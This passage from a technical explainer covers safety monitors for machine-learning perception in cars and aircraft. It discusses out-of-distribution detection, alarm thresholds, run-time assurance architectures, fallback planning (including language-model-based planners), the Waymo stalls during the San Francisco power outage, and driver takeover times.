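The OOD monitor also failed to detect some damage. Medium "frosted" blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to about 39%. The monitor rejected 19.4% of these images, almost the same share as of the undamaged ones. The detector was wrong on 31% of the rejected images and 41% of the accepted ones. In five more of the 15 versions, the detector's error rate was also higher on the accepted images than on the whole set, so using the monitor was slightly worse than rejecting the same number of images at random.

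The model-scope monitor, the best of the three on undamaged images, did badly under noise. At medium strength it rejected 18% of the images, and the error rate among the rest rose from 60% to 69%. This is probably because, like other per-object monitors, it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway altogether.

Dario and colleagues reasonably argue that a high rejection rate for damaged images is acceptable because such damage is rare. Their argument does not cover undamaged images, which the monitor also checks. If one image in a hundred had medium noise, then for every noisy image the OOD monitor caught, it would also reject about 15 undamaged images that the detector had read correctly.

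### Counting accidents instead of images

Rejecting an image can have very different consequences in different systems. In their general form, the three metrics of Guerin and colleagues are therefore based on two scores for the whole system after each prediction, one for safety and one for progress with its task. Safety gain is the average rise in the safety score when the monitor is added. Residual hazard is how far the monitored system's safety score still falls below that of a system with a perfect model. Availability cost is the average drop in the progress score when the monitor is added.

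Researchers tested a monitor in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of an automated car. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and looked for detections that appeared too suddenly. If it found a problem, the car stopped. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different kinds of image damage.

The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors when assessed image by image, and reduced availability by only 0.065. Its results were much less impressive when measured by accidents. The car hit the pedestrian in about eight of the 53 runs without the monitor and in about four with it, and the monitor cut driving time by 80% because one false alarm was enough to stop the car for the rest of the run. A real car could start again, so the 80% probably overstates the loss, but the image-by-image availability figure leaves out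 the effect of stopping entirely.

False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another test, the team studied a drone that has lost its position and must choose a landing site from a camera image. A monitor re-examined each candidate site at higher resolution and rejected those that seemed to contain a road or a building. It caught about 80% of the unsafe candidates, but reduced the hazard at the places where the drone would finally land by only about a third. If the monitor rejects the only good site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is.

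The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* likewise recommends judging a monitor within its system, for example by running the same simulated scenarios with and without it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) used the same three metrics to compare monitors for a car's perception system. To use the metrics, someone still has to judge how bad each outcome is. Misreading a 30 km/h limit as 20 matters less than misreading a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit, but a simple count of errors gives them equal weight.

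### Near and far test sets

Most published comparisons still use OOD detection, and the results depend heavily on which images count as OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), a shared set of tests and methods, distinguishes near-OOD images, which differ from the training images only in content, from far-OOD images, which also differ obviously in style. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of small photographs.

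For the European sign detector, a new sign photographed by the car's own camera would be near-OOD, and a close-up of knitted fabric would be far-OOD. The fabric is easier to detect because almost any property of the image distinguishes it from the training images. It is also much less likely to appear on a road, so a monitor's high score on far-OOD images is little evidence that it can detect new signs, which matter more.

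*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the tests to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. It also added a "full-spectrum" setting, in which a monitor should accept familiar categories even when their appearance has changed, such as a stop sign at night. This setting is closer to what a car needs, provided the model can still recognise the sign. It penalises monitors that react to any change in appearance, as the runway detector's OOD monitor did.

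Newer methods have not clearly improved on the oldest one, which uses the highest softmax probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this method still tends to match the best results, even on more sophisticated benchmarks.

Tuning a method for one test set can also make it worse on others. Li and colleagues started with the Mahalanobis distance between features and kept only the 32 combinations of features most useful for detecting one near-OOD set, ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC rose on that set but fell significantly on images of textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. A developer can use a benchmark to shortlist methods, but the final choice requires a test on errors made by the model to be monitored.

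### When detection can't be learned

A benchmark covers a few OOD sets, and a monitor that does well on them may fail on others. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible as the number of training examples grows, for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions it might face.

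Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable if the detector might face any pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose a detector trained only on European signs must reject Chinese ones, and 20% of each are so blurred that they look the same. The detector can accept all the blurred signs or reject them all. If 10% of the signs it sees are Chinese, accepting the blurred signs causes errors on 2% of all signs, and rejecting them causes errors on 18%. If 90% are Chinese, these figures are reversed. The detector can't learn which choice is better from training data that contain only European signs.

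The proof turns this into a condition. If α is the share of OOD inputs, detection can be learned only if, for every α,

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on OOD inputs.

In the example, a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar signs, and one that rejects everything makes none on OOD signs, so the right-hand side is 0. But no single detector avoids both kinds of error, and at α = 0.1 the left-hand side is 2%.

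Ruling out overlap is not enough. The longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives three conditions under which detection remains unlearnable when the distributions never overlap:

- The detector comes from a family of rules with limited flexibility, which mathematicians measure by its VC dimension. Neural networks of a fixed size generally belong to such families.
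- For every input, at least one rule in the family rejects it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

Roughly, OOD inputs may lie in the gaps between training examples, and a rule with limited flexibility can't exclude every gap. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection when OOD and in-distribution inputs don't overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible 512 by 512 colour images has about 1.9 million digits, so meeting it doesn't help in practice.

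Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work in every setting, but they prove that detection can succeed in narrower cases, including when images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. This fits the benchmarks' division of out-of-distribution data into near and far.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection may be less hopeless than these theorems suggest. If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every familiar input, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

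However, nobody can say in advance how many examples this takes, because the familiar region might be any size. Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learnability. If the region's size has a known limit, a fixed number of examples is enough for any required accuracy. They found similar results for non-overlapping distributions with sufficiently smooth densities. But they also proved that a lack of overlap alone is not enough, even by their weaker standard, which disproved an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

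Using this result on a car would require knowing τ, but no one can measure the distance to signs that don't exist yet. A new sign may differ from an old one by a single stripe. The number of examples needed is also an obstacle, because in the worst case they have to cover the whole familiar region. The runway images could not do that even for six parameters divided into ten steps each.

### Are the detectors answering the wrong question?

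Li and colleagues argue that when unfamiliar images are hard to separate from familiar ones in their raw form, the features of a trained network often don't separate them either. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily.

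They argue from this that feature-based and confidence-based detectors do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those in training, and a confidence-based detector measures whether the model is unsure which familiar label to give. For example, the model is confident about an out-of-distribution dog whose features resemble a cat's, but uncertain about an ambiguous photograph from the training distribution.

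To estimate how much detection error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, though a real detector would not have the OOD images for training. They did this for four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and three OOD sets. On the difficult sets, even this "oracle" could not separate the two groups cleanly. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is slightly too strong, because a detector with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one. But the result is good evidence that much of the needed information is missing from the features.

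Other features interfere with detection. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer network design, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. A developer can't choose features this way without knowing which OOD inputs to expect. They also examined larger models, ensembles and training with sample outliers, and concluded that none of them fixes the mismatch.

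If a safety monitor's job is to reject wrong answers, as Guérin and colleagues propose, it doesn't need to determine whether an input comes from the training distribution. Measuring uncertainty about the label then makes sense, because the model may well get an ambiguous photograph wrong even if it is from that distribution. This answers the objection that familiar images can also produce uncertainty. But uncertainty doesn't help with a dog that the network confidently calls a cat, and missing it is a failure whether the monitor's job is to detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers.

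### Keeping only the features that matter

Another reply is to restrict the monitor to features relevant to the task. A runway detector should work equally well whether the surrounding fields are green or brown, so a monitor that reacts to their colour mostly produces false alarms. The chest X-ray experiments in the previous section support this restriction, because a test on all of a classifier's features raised alarms about changes that did not affect the outputs of interest.

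Deciding which features are relevant is difficult. If the developer keeps only the features the model's answer depends on, the monitor ignores whatever the model ignores. In many European countries, the sign that ends a 50 km/h limit shows the same number as the sign that starts it, but with a diagonal stripe and no red ring. Suppose a detector reads speed limits from the digits alone, as in an earlier example. The stripe doesn't affect its answer, so a monitor restricted to the model's relevant features also discards the stripe and accepts "50 km/h limit" for a sign that ends the limit. For the same reason, a monitor that checks only the network's outputs would have missed the dogs.

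Engineers can instead choose the features from their knowledge of the task. They know that the ring and the stripe change a sign's meaning, and that the corners of a runway must form a shape consistent with the aircraft's position. A separate check on these features doesn't depend on what the model learned, but it covers only the features that someone thought to include. Developers can test either kind of monitor with pairs of images that differ in one feature, such as a sign with and without its stripe. If the model gives the same answer for both images and the monitor accepts both, the monitor has missed at least one error.

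## What the system does after an alarm

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if the condition it should detect is rare. Suppose one video frame in 1,000 is truly outside a car's limits, and the monitor rejects 95% of those frames and 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 frames, it correctly rejects 95 and wrongly rejects 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. At 10 frames a second, it raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, which is too many for the car to brake each time.

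A common remedy is to respond only after several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000, which would leave about 4.5 false responses an hour. But successive video frames show almost the same scene, so a low sun that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 1,800 false alarms an hour come in about 360 runs. Of those runs, 64% last at least three frames, so the car still responds wrongly about 230 times an hour. Developers therefore need to count runs of false alarms in recorded drives, because the single-frame rate doesn't show how often the car will react.

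Real conditions also last for many consecutive frames. If one frame in 1,000 is foggy, that might be six minutes of fog in 100 hours of driving, which gives the monitor 3,600 frames in which to detect it. Waiting for two more alarms takes 0.2 seconds, which hardly matters for fog but can matter a great deal if someone steps into the road.

### Setting a threshold from costs

A developer can choose a threshold by comparing what the errors cost:

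cost per frame = π × m × C_miss + (1 − π) × f × C_false.

Here π is the share of frames outside the limits, m is the share of those that the monitor misses, and f is the share of the other frames that it rejects. C_miss and C_false are the average costs of a miss and a false alarm. The table gives the cost per 1,000 frames for three invented thresholds, with π = 0.001 and a cost of 1 for each false alarm:

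| Threshold | Caught | False alarm rate | Cost if a miss costs 100 | If 1,000 | If 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 25 | 205 | 2,005 |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 55 | 100 | 550 |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 201 | 210 | 300 |

Each threshold is the best choice in one column. If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the low threshold is worse than having no monitor. The best choice also changes with the conditions. If fog raises the share of frames outside the limits from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the low threshold becomes the best choice even when a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

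If the monitor produces a calibrated probability p that the input is outside the limits, the rule is simpler. Accepting the input costs p × C_miss on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × C_false, so the system should reject it when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a real problem is 1,000 times as harmful as responding unnecessarily, the system should respond whenever the probability of a problem is above about 0.1%. For example, it should respond even when there is a 99.8% chance that nothing is wrong.

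Nobody can precisely weigh the harm from a missed alarm against the harm from a false one, since the first is often an injury and the second a delay. But the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Easing off the accelerator for a second does very little harm, while stopping on a freeway can cause a crash. One monitor can therefore have several thresholds, with a low one for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

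### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have a standard design for using a component they can't fully verify. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the Simplex architecture, which other researchers proposed in 1998. A complex controller, which may be learned, runs the system most of the time. A simpler controller, which engineers have verified by conventional methods, can take over when needed. A monitor and a switch determine which of the two is in control.

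For example, a learned autopilot might fly an efficient route through hills, while the simple controller can only level the wings and climb to keep the aircraft safe. The system has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent a crash. If that controller needs 50 m of height to pull out of a descent, switching at 30 m is too late.

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) turns this design into an aviation standard, F3269, and calls the approach run-time assurance. The standard, from a body that publishes technical standards for many industries, surrounds the complex function with four trusted components:

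- An input manager checks incoming data before the other trusted components use them.
- A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour by the complex function or by the whole aircraft.
- A switch passes on the output of whichever function the monitor selects.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft in a safe state.

The standard also separates a "predefined bound" from a stricter trigger threshold, which is like the DLR drone's warning limits. The monitor acts at the trigger threshold because exceeding the bound counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system itself.

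Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain that the trusted components need the level of assurance that the complex function's task would normally require. If an unverified autopilot performs a task that could cause a fatal crash, the most demanding verification work therefore moves to smaller and simpler components. Every operating point also needs a monitor that can detect trouble there and a recovery function that works there. If either is missing, the developer has to build it or forbid operation at that point, which can make the operational design domain (ODD) smaller than the learned component alone would allow.

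Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the goal as an architecture in which a learned component may behave unexpectedly without affecting safety. This is realistic for a controller, because an altimeter can show that the aircraft is too low whatever the autopilot does. It is much harder for perception. If the DLR person detector misses someone on the landing pad, the aircraft's height and speed remain normal, so a monitor that checks only those will not react. Torens and colleagues found little published work on using run-time assurance to check a component's inputs, and propose adding their ODD and image monitors to do this.

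There is also no simple, verified person detector to switch to, so the recovery function has to work without one, for instance by aborting the landing and flying to another site.

### How early the switch has to act

The 2017 edition of F3269 divides the time a recovery takes into stages: processing the sensor data, making the decision, starting the recovery and completing it. The same calculation works for a road vehicle. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), takes 10 pictures a second, waits for three alarms in a row, and can brake at 5 m/s² on a wet road:

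| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the first picture | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| Waiting for two more alarms | 0.2 s | 5 m |
| Deciding and switching | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| Building up brake pressure | 0.2 s | 5 m |
| Braking to a stop | 5.0 s | 62.5 m |
| Total | 5.6 s | 77.5 m |

If the monitor can detect an obstacle only from 70 m away, the car has 55 m left when it starts braking and hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. Acting on the first alarm would reduce the impact speed to 18 km/h but would cause many more false stops. At 85 km/h instead of 90, the car could wait for three alarms and still stop just in time. The monitor's detection range therefore limits how fast the car can safely drive, and the developer should add a margin for worn brakes and poorer grip.

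### Choosing a fallback

A fallback is what the system does instead of using the rejected output. Stopping is only one of several:

| Fallback | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one output | Recent outputs that still describe the scene | They soon go out of date |
| Use another sensor | A sensor that the same condition doesn't affect | It may provide less detail |
| Slow down | Traffic behind that can react | The system still relies on its perception |
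| Stop | A safe place within reach | The vehicle may block others |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is available and has enough time | The person may respond late |

Ignoring the model's output works only for a very short time. At 10 frames a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between frames, so the car can use the previous position if it rejects one frame. If it rejects every frame for two seconds, the pedestrian may have moved 3 m, enough to step from the kerb into the car's path.

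Another sensor helps most if it works differently from the first. A second camera of the same type adds little protection against fog because it will probably miss the same objects. Radar works better than a camera in fog, but it can't read speed limit signs.

Slowing down is often the best response to an uncertain alarm. Reducing speed from 25 to 15 m/s shortens the braking distance in the example from 62.5 to 22.5 m and gives the car more time to examine whatever caused the alarm. If the alarm turns out to be false, the passengers lose a few seconds.

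A system can combine these responses. It might reuse the last output for a few frames, slow down if the alarms continue, and pull off the road if they persist for several seconds. Hodge and colleagues point out that developers need to specify the response to an alarm before deployment, including the immediate action, how to assess the alarm's impact and how to correct its cause.

When an automated vehicle can't continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. A car stopped on a hard shoulder is usually much safer than one stopped in a traffic lane, so driving slowly to the shoulder may be safer than braking at once for a car that has lost one camera. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so an air taxi that aborts a landing needs enough energy to reach another site, and its planners have to reserve that energy before take-off.

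### Stopping during the San Francisco power cut

A stopped vehicle can also put other people in danger. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo taxis stopped before intersections with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

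According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledged that a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion in some cases. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

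City officials described more serious consequences. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that staff had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and that emergency workers moved at least two. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) quotes the mayor's 5:46 p.m. text message to Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine.

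The number of cars that stalled is less clear. SFCTA put it at more than 1,500, but *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars may have been much lower. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, since a car might have stopped in a traffic jam away from any intersection.

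In Waymo's flood recall, the car detected the hazard but did not respond adequately. Here, each car's response was reasonable on its own, but too many cars needed help at once. A backlog can build quickly. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and five staff can each answer one request a minute. The staff receive 100 requests an hour and can answer 300. If a power cut makes every car ask twice an hour, they receive 2,000. After 30 minutes, 850 requests are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait almost three hours.

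An operator that plans its staffing as if requests for remote help were independent will have far too few people when one event affects the whole fleet. This resembles the mistake of treating video frames as independent. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, so outsiders can't judge how much spare capacity it had.

Wang reported that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so the cars don't need to ask for help at dark traffic lights. This should prevent another backlog. But the change also removes a human check when many drivers and pedestrians are behaving unusually, and a mistaken message could affect every car. Waymo therefore needs evidence that its cars handle dark intersections well without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings provide some evidence, but the company did not say how many involved help from staff.

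### Preparing several escape routes in advance

Engineers usually choose a system's fallbacks when they design it, but an unusual scene can make the standard fallback dangerous. For example, a delivery drone's backup landing site might be on fire. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that uses a language model to determine whether an unfamiliar scene is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use.

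AESOP has a fast stage and a slow one. An object detector lists what is in the camera image, and a small language model converts the list to a vector. The fast stage compares this vector with those from earlier normal operation and raises an alarm if it is too different. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the normal scores, so about 5% of normal observations should trigger an alarm. At 10 observations a second, this could again mean about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Each does fairly little harm, however, because an alarm only starts the slow stage, in which a large language model examines the list.

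The large model takes time to answer, and a fast drone might fly too far to reach a landing site while it waits. AESOP keeps several flight plans ready, one to each backup site. The plans all begin with the same path, which lasts as long as the model might take to answer, and the drone follows this path after an alarm. Sharing a path usually makes the drone slow down, which keeps all the sites within reach.

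In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the fallback site that the language model chose. An earlier method that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and a planner that looked for an escape route only after the danger was detected succeeded in 15%. AESOP's result shows that its planning works, but doesn't measure whether the model chose good sites.

The researchers tested the model's judgement separately on written descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might encounter:

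| Model, reasoning step by step | Dangerous scenes recognised | Harmless scenes called dangerous | Average answer time on the drone hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When the researchers measured cloud queries from the drone's computer, both models took longer on average. The simulated drone, flying at its average speed of 2.5 m/s, would travel about 47 m while GPT-4 answered. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but AESOP's safety guarantee will still depend on a reliable upper limit for the delay. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do if the answer arrives too late.

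They also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the box, it diverted to a blue one, and when both were occupied, it went to a holding area. These flights demonstrate the complete system but are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Finding new places to land

AESOP can use only the backup sites that engineers give it. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that finds sites during normal operation. An engineer provides a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", and a vision-language model marks suitable places in the camera image. FORTRESS stores their coordinates for use after an alarm.

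Language models also list possible dangers in advance, such as high temperatures or nearby people. A smaller model converts these dangers and descriptions of safe scenes to vectors, and FORTRESS uses the safe scenes to set a similarity threshold for each danger. After an alarm, it searches for a path to a stored landing site, avoiding areas whose descriptions are too similar to a danger. If it can't find a safe path, it tries another site.

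This puts most of the slow work before the emergency. On the drone, finding landing sites took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, checking a description for danger took 0.011 seconds, and planning a path took 1.28 seconds. That is still long for a fast vehicle, since a drone flying at 10 m/s would cover almost 13 m before it had a plan.

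Ganai and colleagues tested the danger check on descriptions from a four-legged robot exploring a room under construction. The best version of the check recognised 82% of the unsafe descriptions and wrongly rejected 2% of the safe ones. When asked directly, the language model o4-mini recognised all the unsafe descriptions but rejected 30% of the safe ones. If missing a danger could cause serious harm, it may be worth accepting o4-mini's false alarms when there is time to wait for its answer.

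The danger check also depended heavily on which model produced the vectors. The model that worked best for the robot was the worst of the three in the researchers' invented tests for boats and road vehicles, so developers would have to test the choice again for each new use.

In simulation, FORTRESS produced safe plans more often than a planner based on AESOP, which did not avoid dangerous areas on the way to its landing site. But the real drone determined its position with motion-capture sensors, which a drone over a city wouldn't have. The vision-language model sometimes suggested landing near people or cars, and a roof that was empty when FORTRESS stored it may be occupied later. The method can't yet plan for moving destinations, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic.

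Neither system fits easily into run-time assurance, because F3269 requires a trusted monitor to select the recovery function, and nobody has verified these language models to that standard. A developer could let the language model rank options that a verified planner has already found reachable and safe, but would still need a simple default in case the model gave no usable answer.

### Returning to normal operation

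F3269 allows the monitor to give control back to the complex function after a recovery. The 2017 edition calls such recoveries temporary and distinguishes them from terminal ones, in which the recovery function stays in control until the flight ends. A patch of glare may justify a temporary recovery, while a failed sensor or a geofence crossing may justify a terminal one.

The system should resume only when most frames in a long series produce no alarm. One frame without an alarm is too little evidence, and requiring every frame to be free of alarms would often stop the system from resuming in normal conditions. If the monitor rejects 5% of normal frames independently, the chance of 50 normal frames in a row without a false alarm is only about 8%. If the rule allows up to six alarms in 50 frames, the chance of passing rises to about 99%. A car still outside its limits has almost no chance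 of passing if the monitor catches 95% of such frames. The true figures will differ because video frames aren't independent, so developers should set the rule using recordings of conditions that clear up and conditions that only seem to.

The system must also be in a state from which the complex function can safely take over. A car that has slowed to walking pace on a hard shoulder needs a gap in the traffic before it can rejoin, even if its camera is working again. An aircraft should be well inside its limits before the complex function takes over, to avoid the chattering described earlier.

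Sometimes the system can determine that an alarm was harmless. In one of the AESOP flights, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast stage, but the language model judged it harmless, and the drone continued to its original landing site. If the same object keeps triggering alarms, the researchers suggest adding it to the stored examples of normal operation. That would save computation, but if the language model misjudged a dangerous object as harmless, adding it could suppress every later alarm about that object.

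Repeated recoveries can also indicate a fault in the complex function, according to the 2017 edition. A developer can set a limit, such as three recoveries in one trip, after which the system makes a terminal recovery and waits for an inspection.

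## People who receive alarms and take over

Some fallbacks end with a person. A car asks its driver to take the wheel, a screening program passes a scan to a radiologist, or a driverless taxi calls its control centre. These people need different information and have very different amounts of time:

| Person | Task | Information needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or pilot | Take control of a moving vehicle | What is around the vehicle, and why the system is giving up control | Seconds |
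| Expert, such as a doctor | Decide a case with a model's advice | How likely the advice is to be wrong in this case | Minutes to days |
| Remote operator | Help one of many vehicles | What the vehicle detects and what it proposes to do | Seconds to minutes, while other vehicles wait |

A driver has no time to read an explanation, and a loud beep tells a radiologist nothing about a scan.

### The ten-second rule

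United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the rules for Level 3 lane keeping described earlier, calls the car's request to the driver a transition demand. It sets this timing:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Alerts the driver, turns off any films or games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself if the driver hasn't responded |

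After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. Otherwise, it aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed during a ten-second wait travels 361 m, then another 163 m while braking at that limit, for a total of 524 m. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 m.

For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before the event even if the driver never responds. It can't do this for an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a truck, so it asks as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake hard or swerve by itself. The driver gets ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop, but the car may reach the hazard much sooner than that.

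The car also has to check that the driver can respond. It requests a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and it requests a takeover if the warning lasts 15 seconds. These checks can show that the driver is present and awake, but not that they know what the traffic is doing.

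### How fast drivers react

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event that required action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

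Comparisons within studies show what makes a difference:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

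The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, often because they look around or adjust their position first. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues therefore say that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a short average takeover time.

Practice makes the overall average look better than it would be on the road. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the measured takeovers weren't a driver's first, whereas a car owner might get the first urgent request after months of uneventful trips. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, and their averages leave out drivers who never responded.

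An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment in which older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long upper tail, about one driver in 12 needs more than 7 seconds, the time many experiments allow, and one in 80 needs more than 10.

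Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and recommend adapting the time to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and deal with the hazard after taking over. Across ten studies, the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This may be too short, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those experiments couldn't show whether more time would have been better. But if the request to take over comes very early, a driver who sees no problem ahead may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

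### Control before understanding

A driver can take control without knowing what is happening. UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving*, from the German insurers' accident researchers, describes a simulator experiment with 60 drivers. These are the times by which slower drivers had completed each step after a very distracting task:

| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
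| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

The first three rows give the time by which 90% of the drivers had acted. These times meet the ten-second rule, but a slow driver may then steer for four seconds or more before checking the mirror. At 120 km/h, the car travels over 130 m in that time. Some drivers crashed or nearly crashed after taking over, but this happened about as often in ordinary manual driving, so the experiment doesn't show that checking the mirror late made driving more dangerous.

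The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a study of 97 drivers in two simulators. While the car drove itself, they watched a film, played Tetris, read, solved puzzles, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn. After two to four minutes, the car signalled them to take over because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared. They had up to 30 seconds to do so and didn't know about the ten-second rule.

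Some drivers took longer than ten seconds to take over, in part because they put things away carefully. Even putting the lid back on a pen could cause a delay. Drivers using a phone often kept using it as they started driving, so they took over faster but less safely. Few drivers checked their mirrors. Most looked at the road and the speedometer, and some looked at the car's display for information.

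The two simulators measured takeover differently, so their exact times are hard to compare. In one, the driver took over by using the wheel or pedals, while in the other the driver said "Ready to drive" and a researcher handed over control. Still, the phone results show why takeover time alone is a poor measure of safety. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) supports this, finding that drivers who were more aware of their situation pressed the mode switch and looked at the road sooner, but that awareness added little to explaining how long they took to gain conscious control.

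A better display could help by giving the reason for the request. A driver can learn what to look for and what to do from a message like "Roadworks, slow to 50", while a beep signals only that something has changed. The Department for Transport recommends clearer, more specific information of this kind, and clearer instructions to put everything down before taking over.

Pilots can have even less time. The runway detector described earlier has an operational design domain (ODD) that extends to within about 150 m of the runway. An aircraft at 70 m/s covers that distance in about two seconds. To take over safely if the monitor raises an alarm there, the pilot must have been following the approach and have already decided what to do.

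### Trusting advice too much or too little

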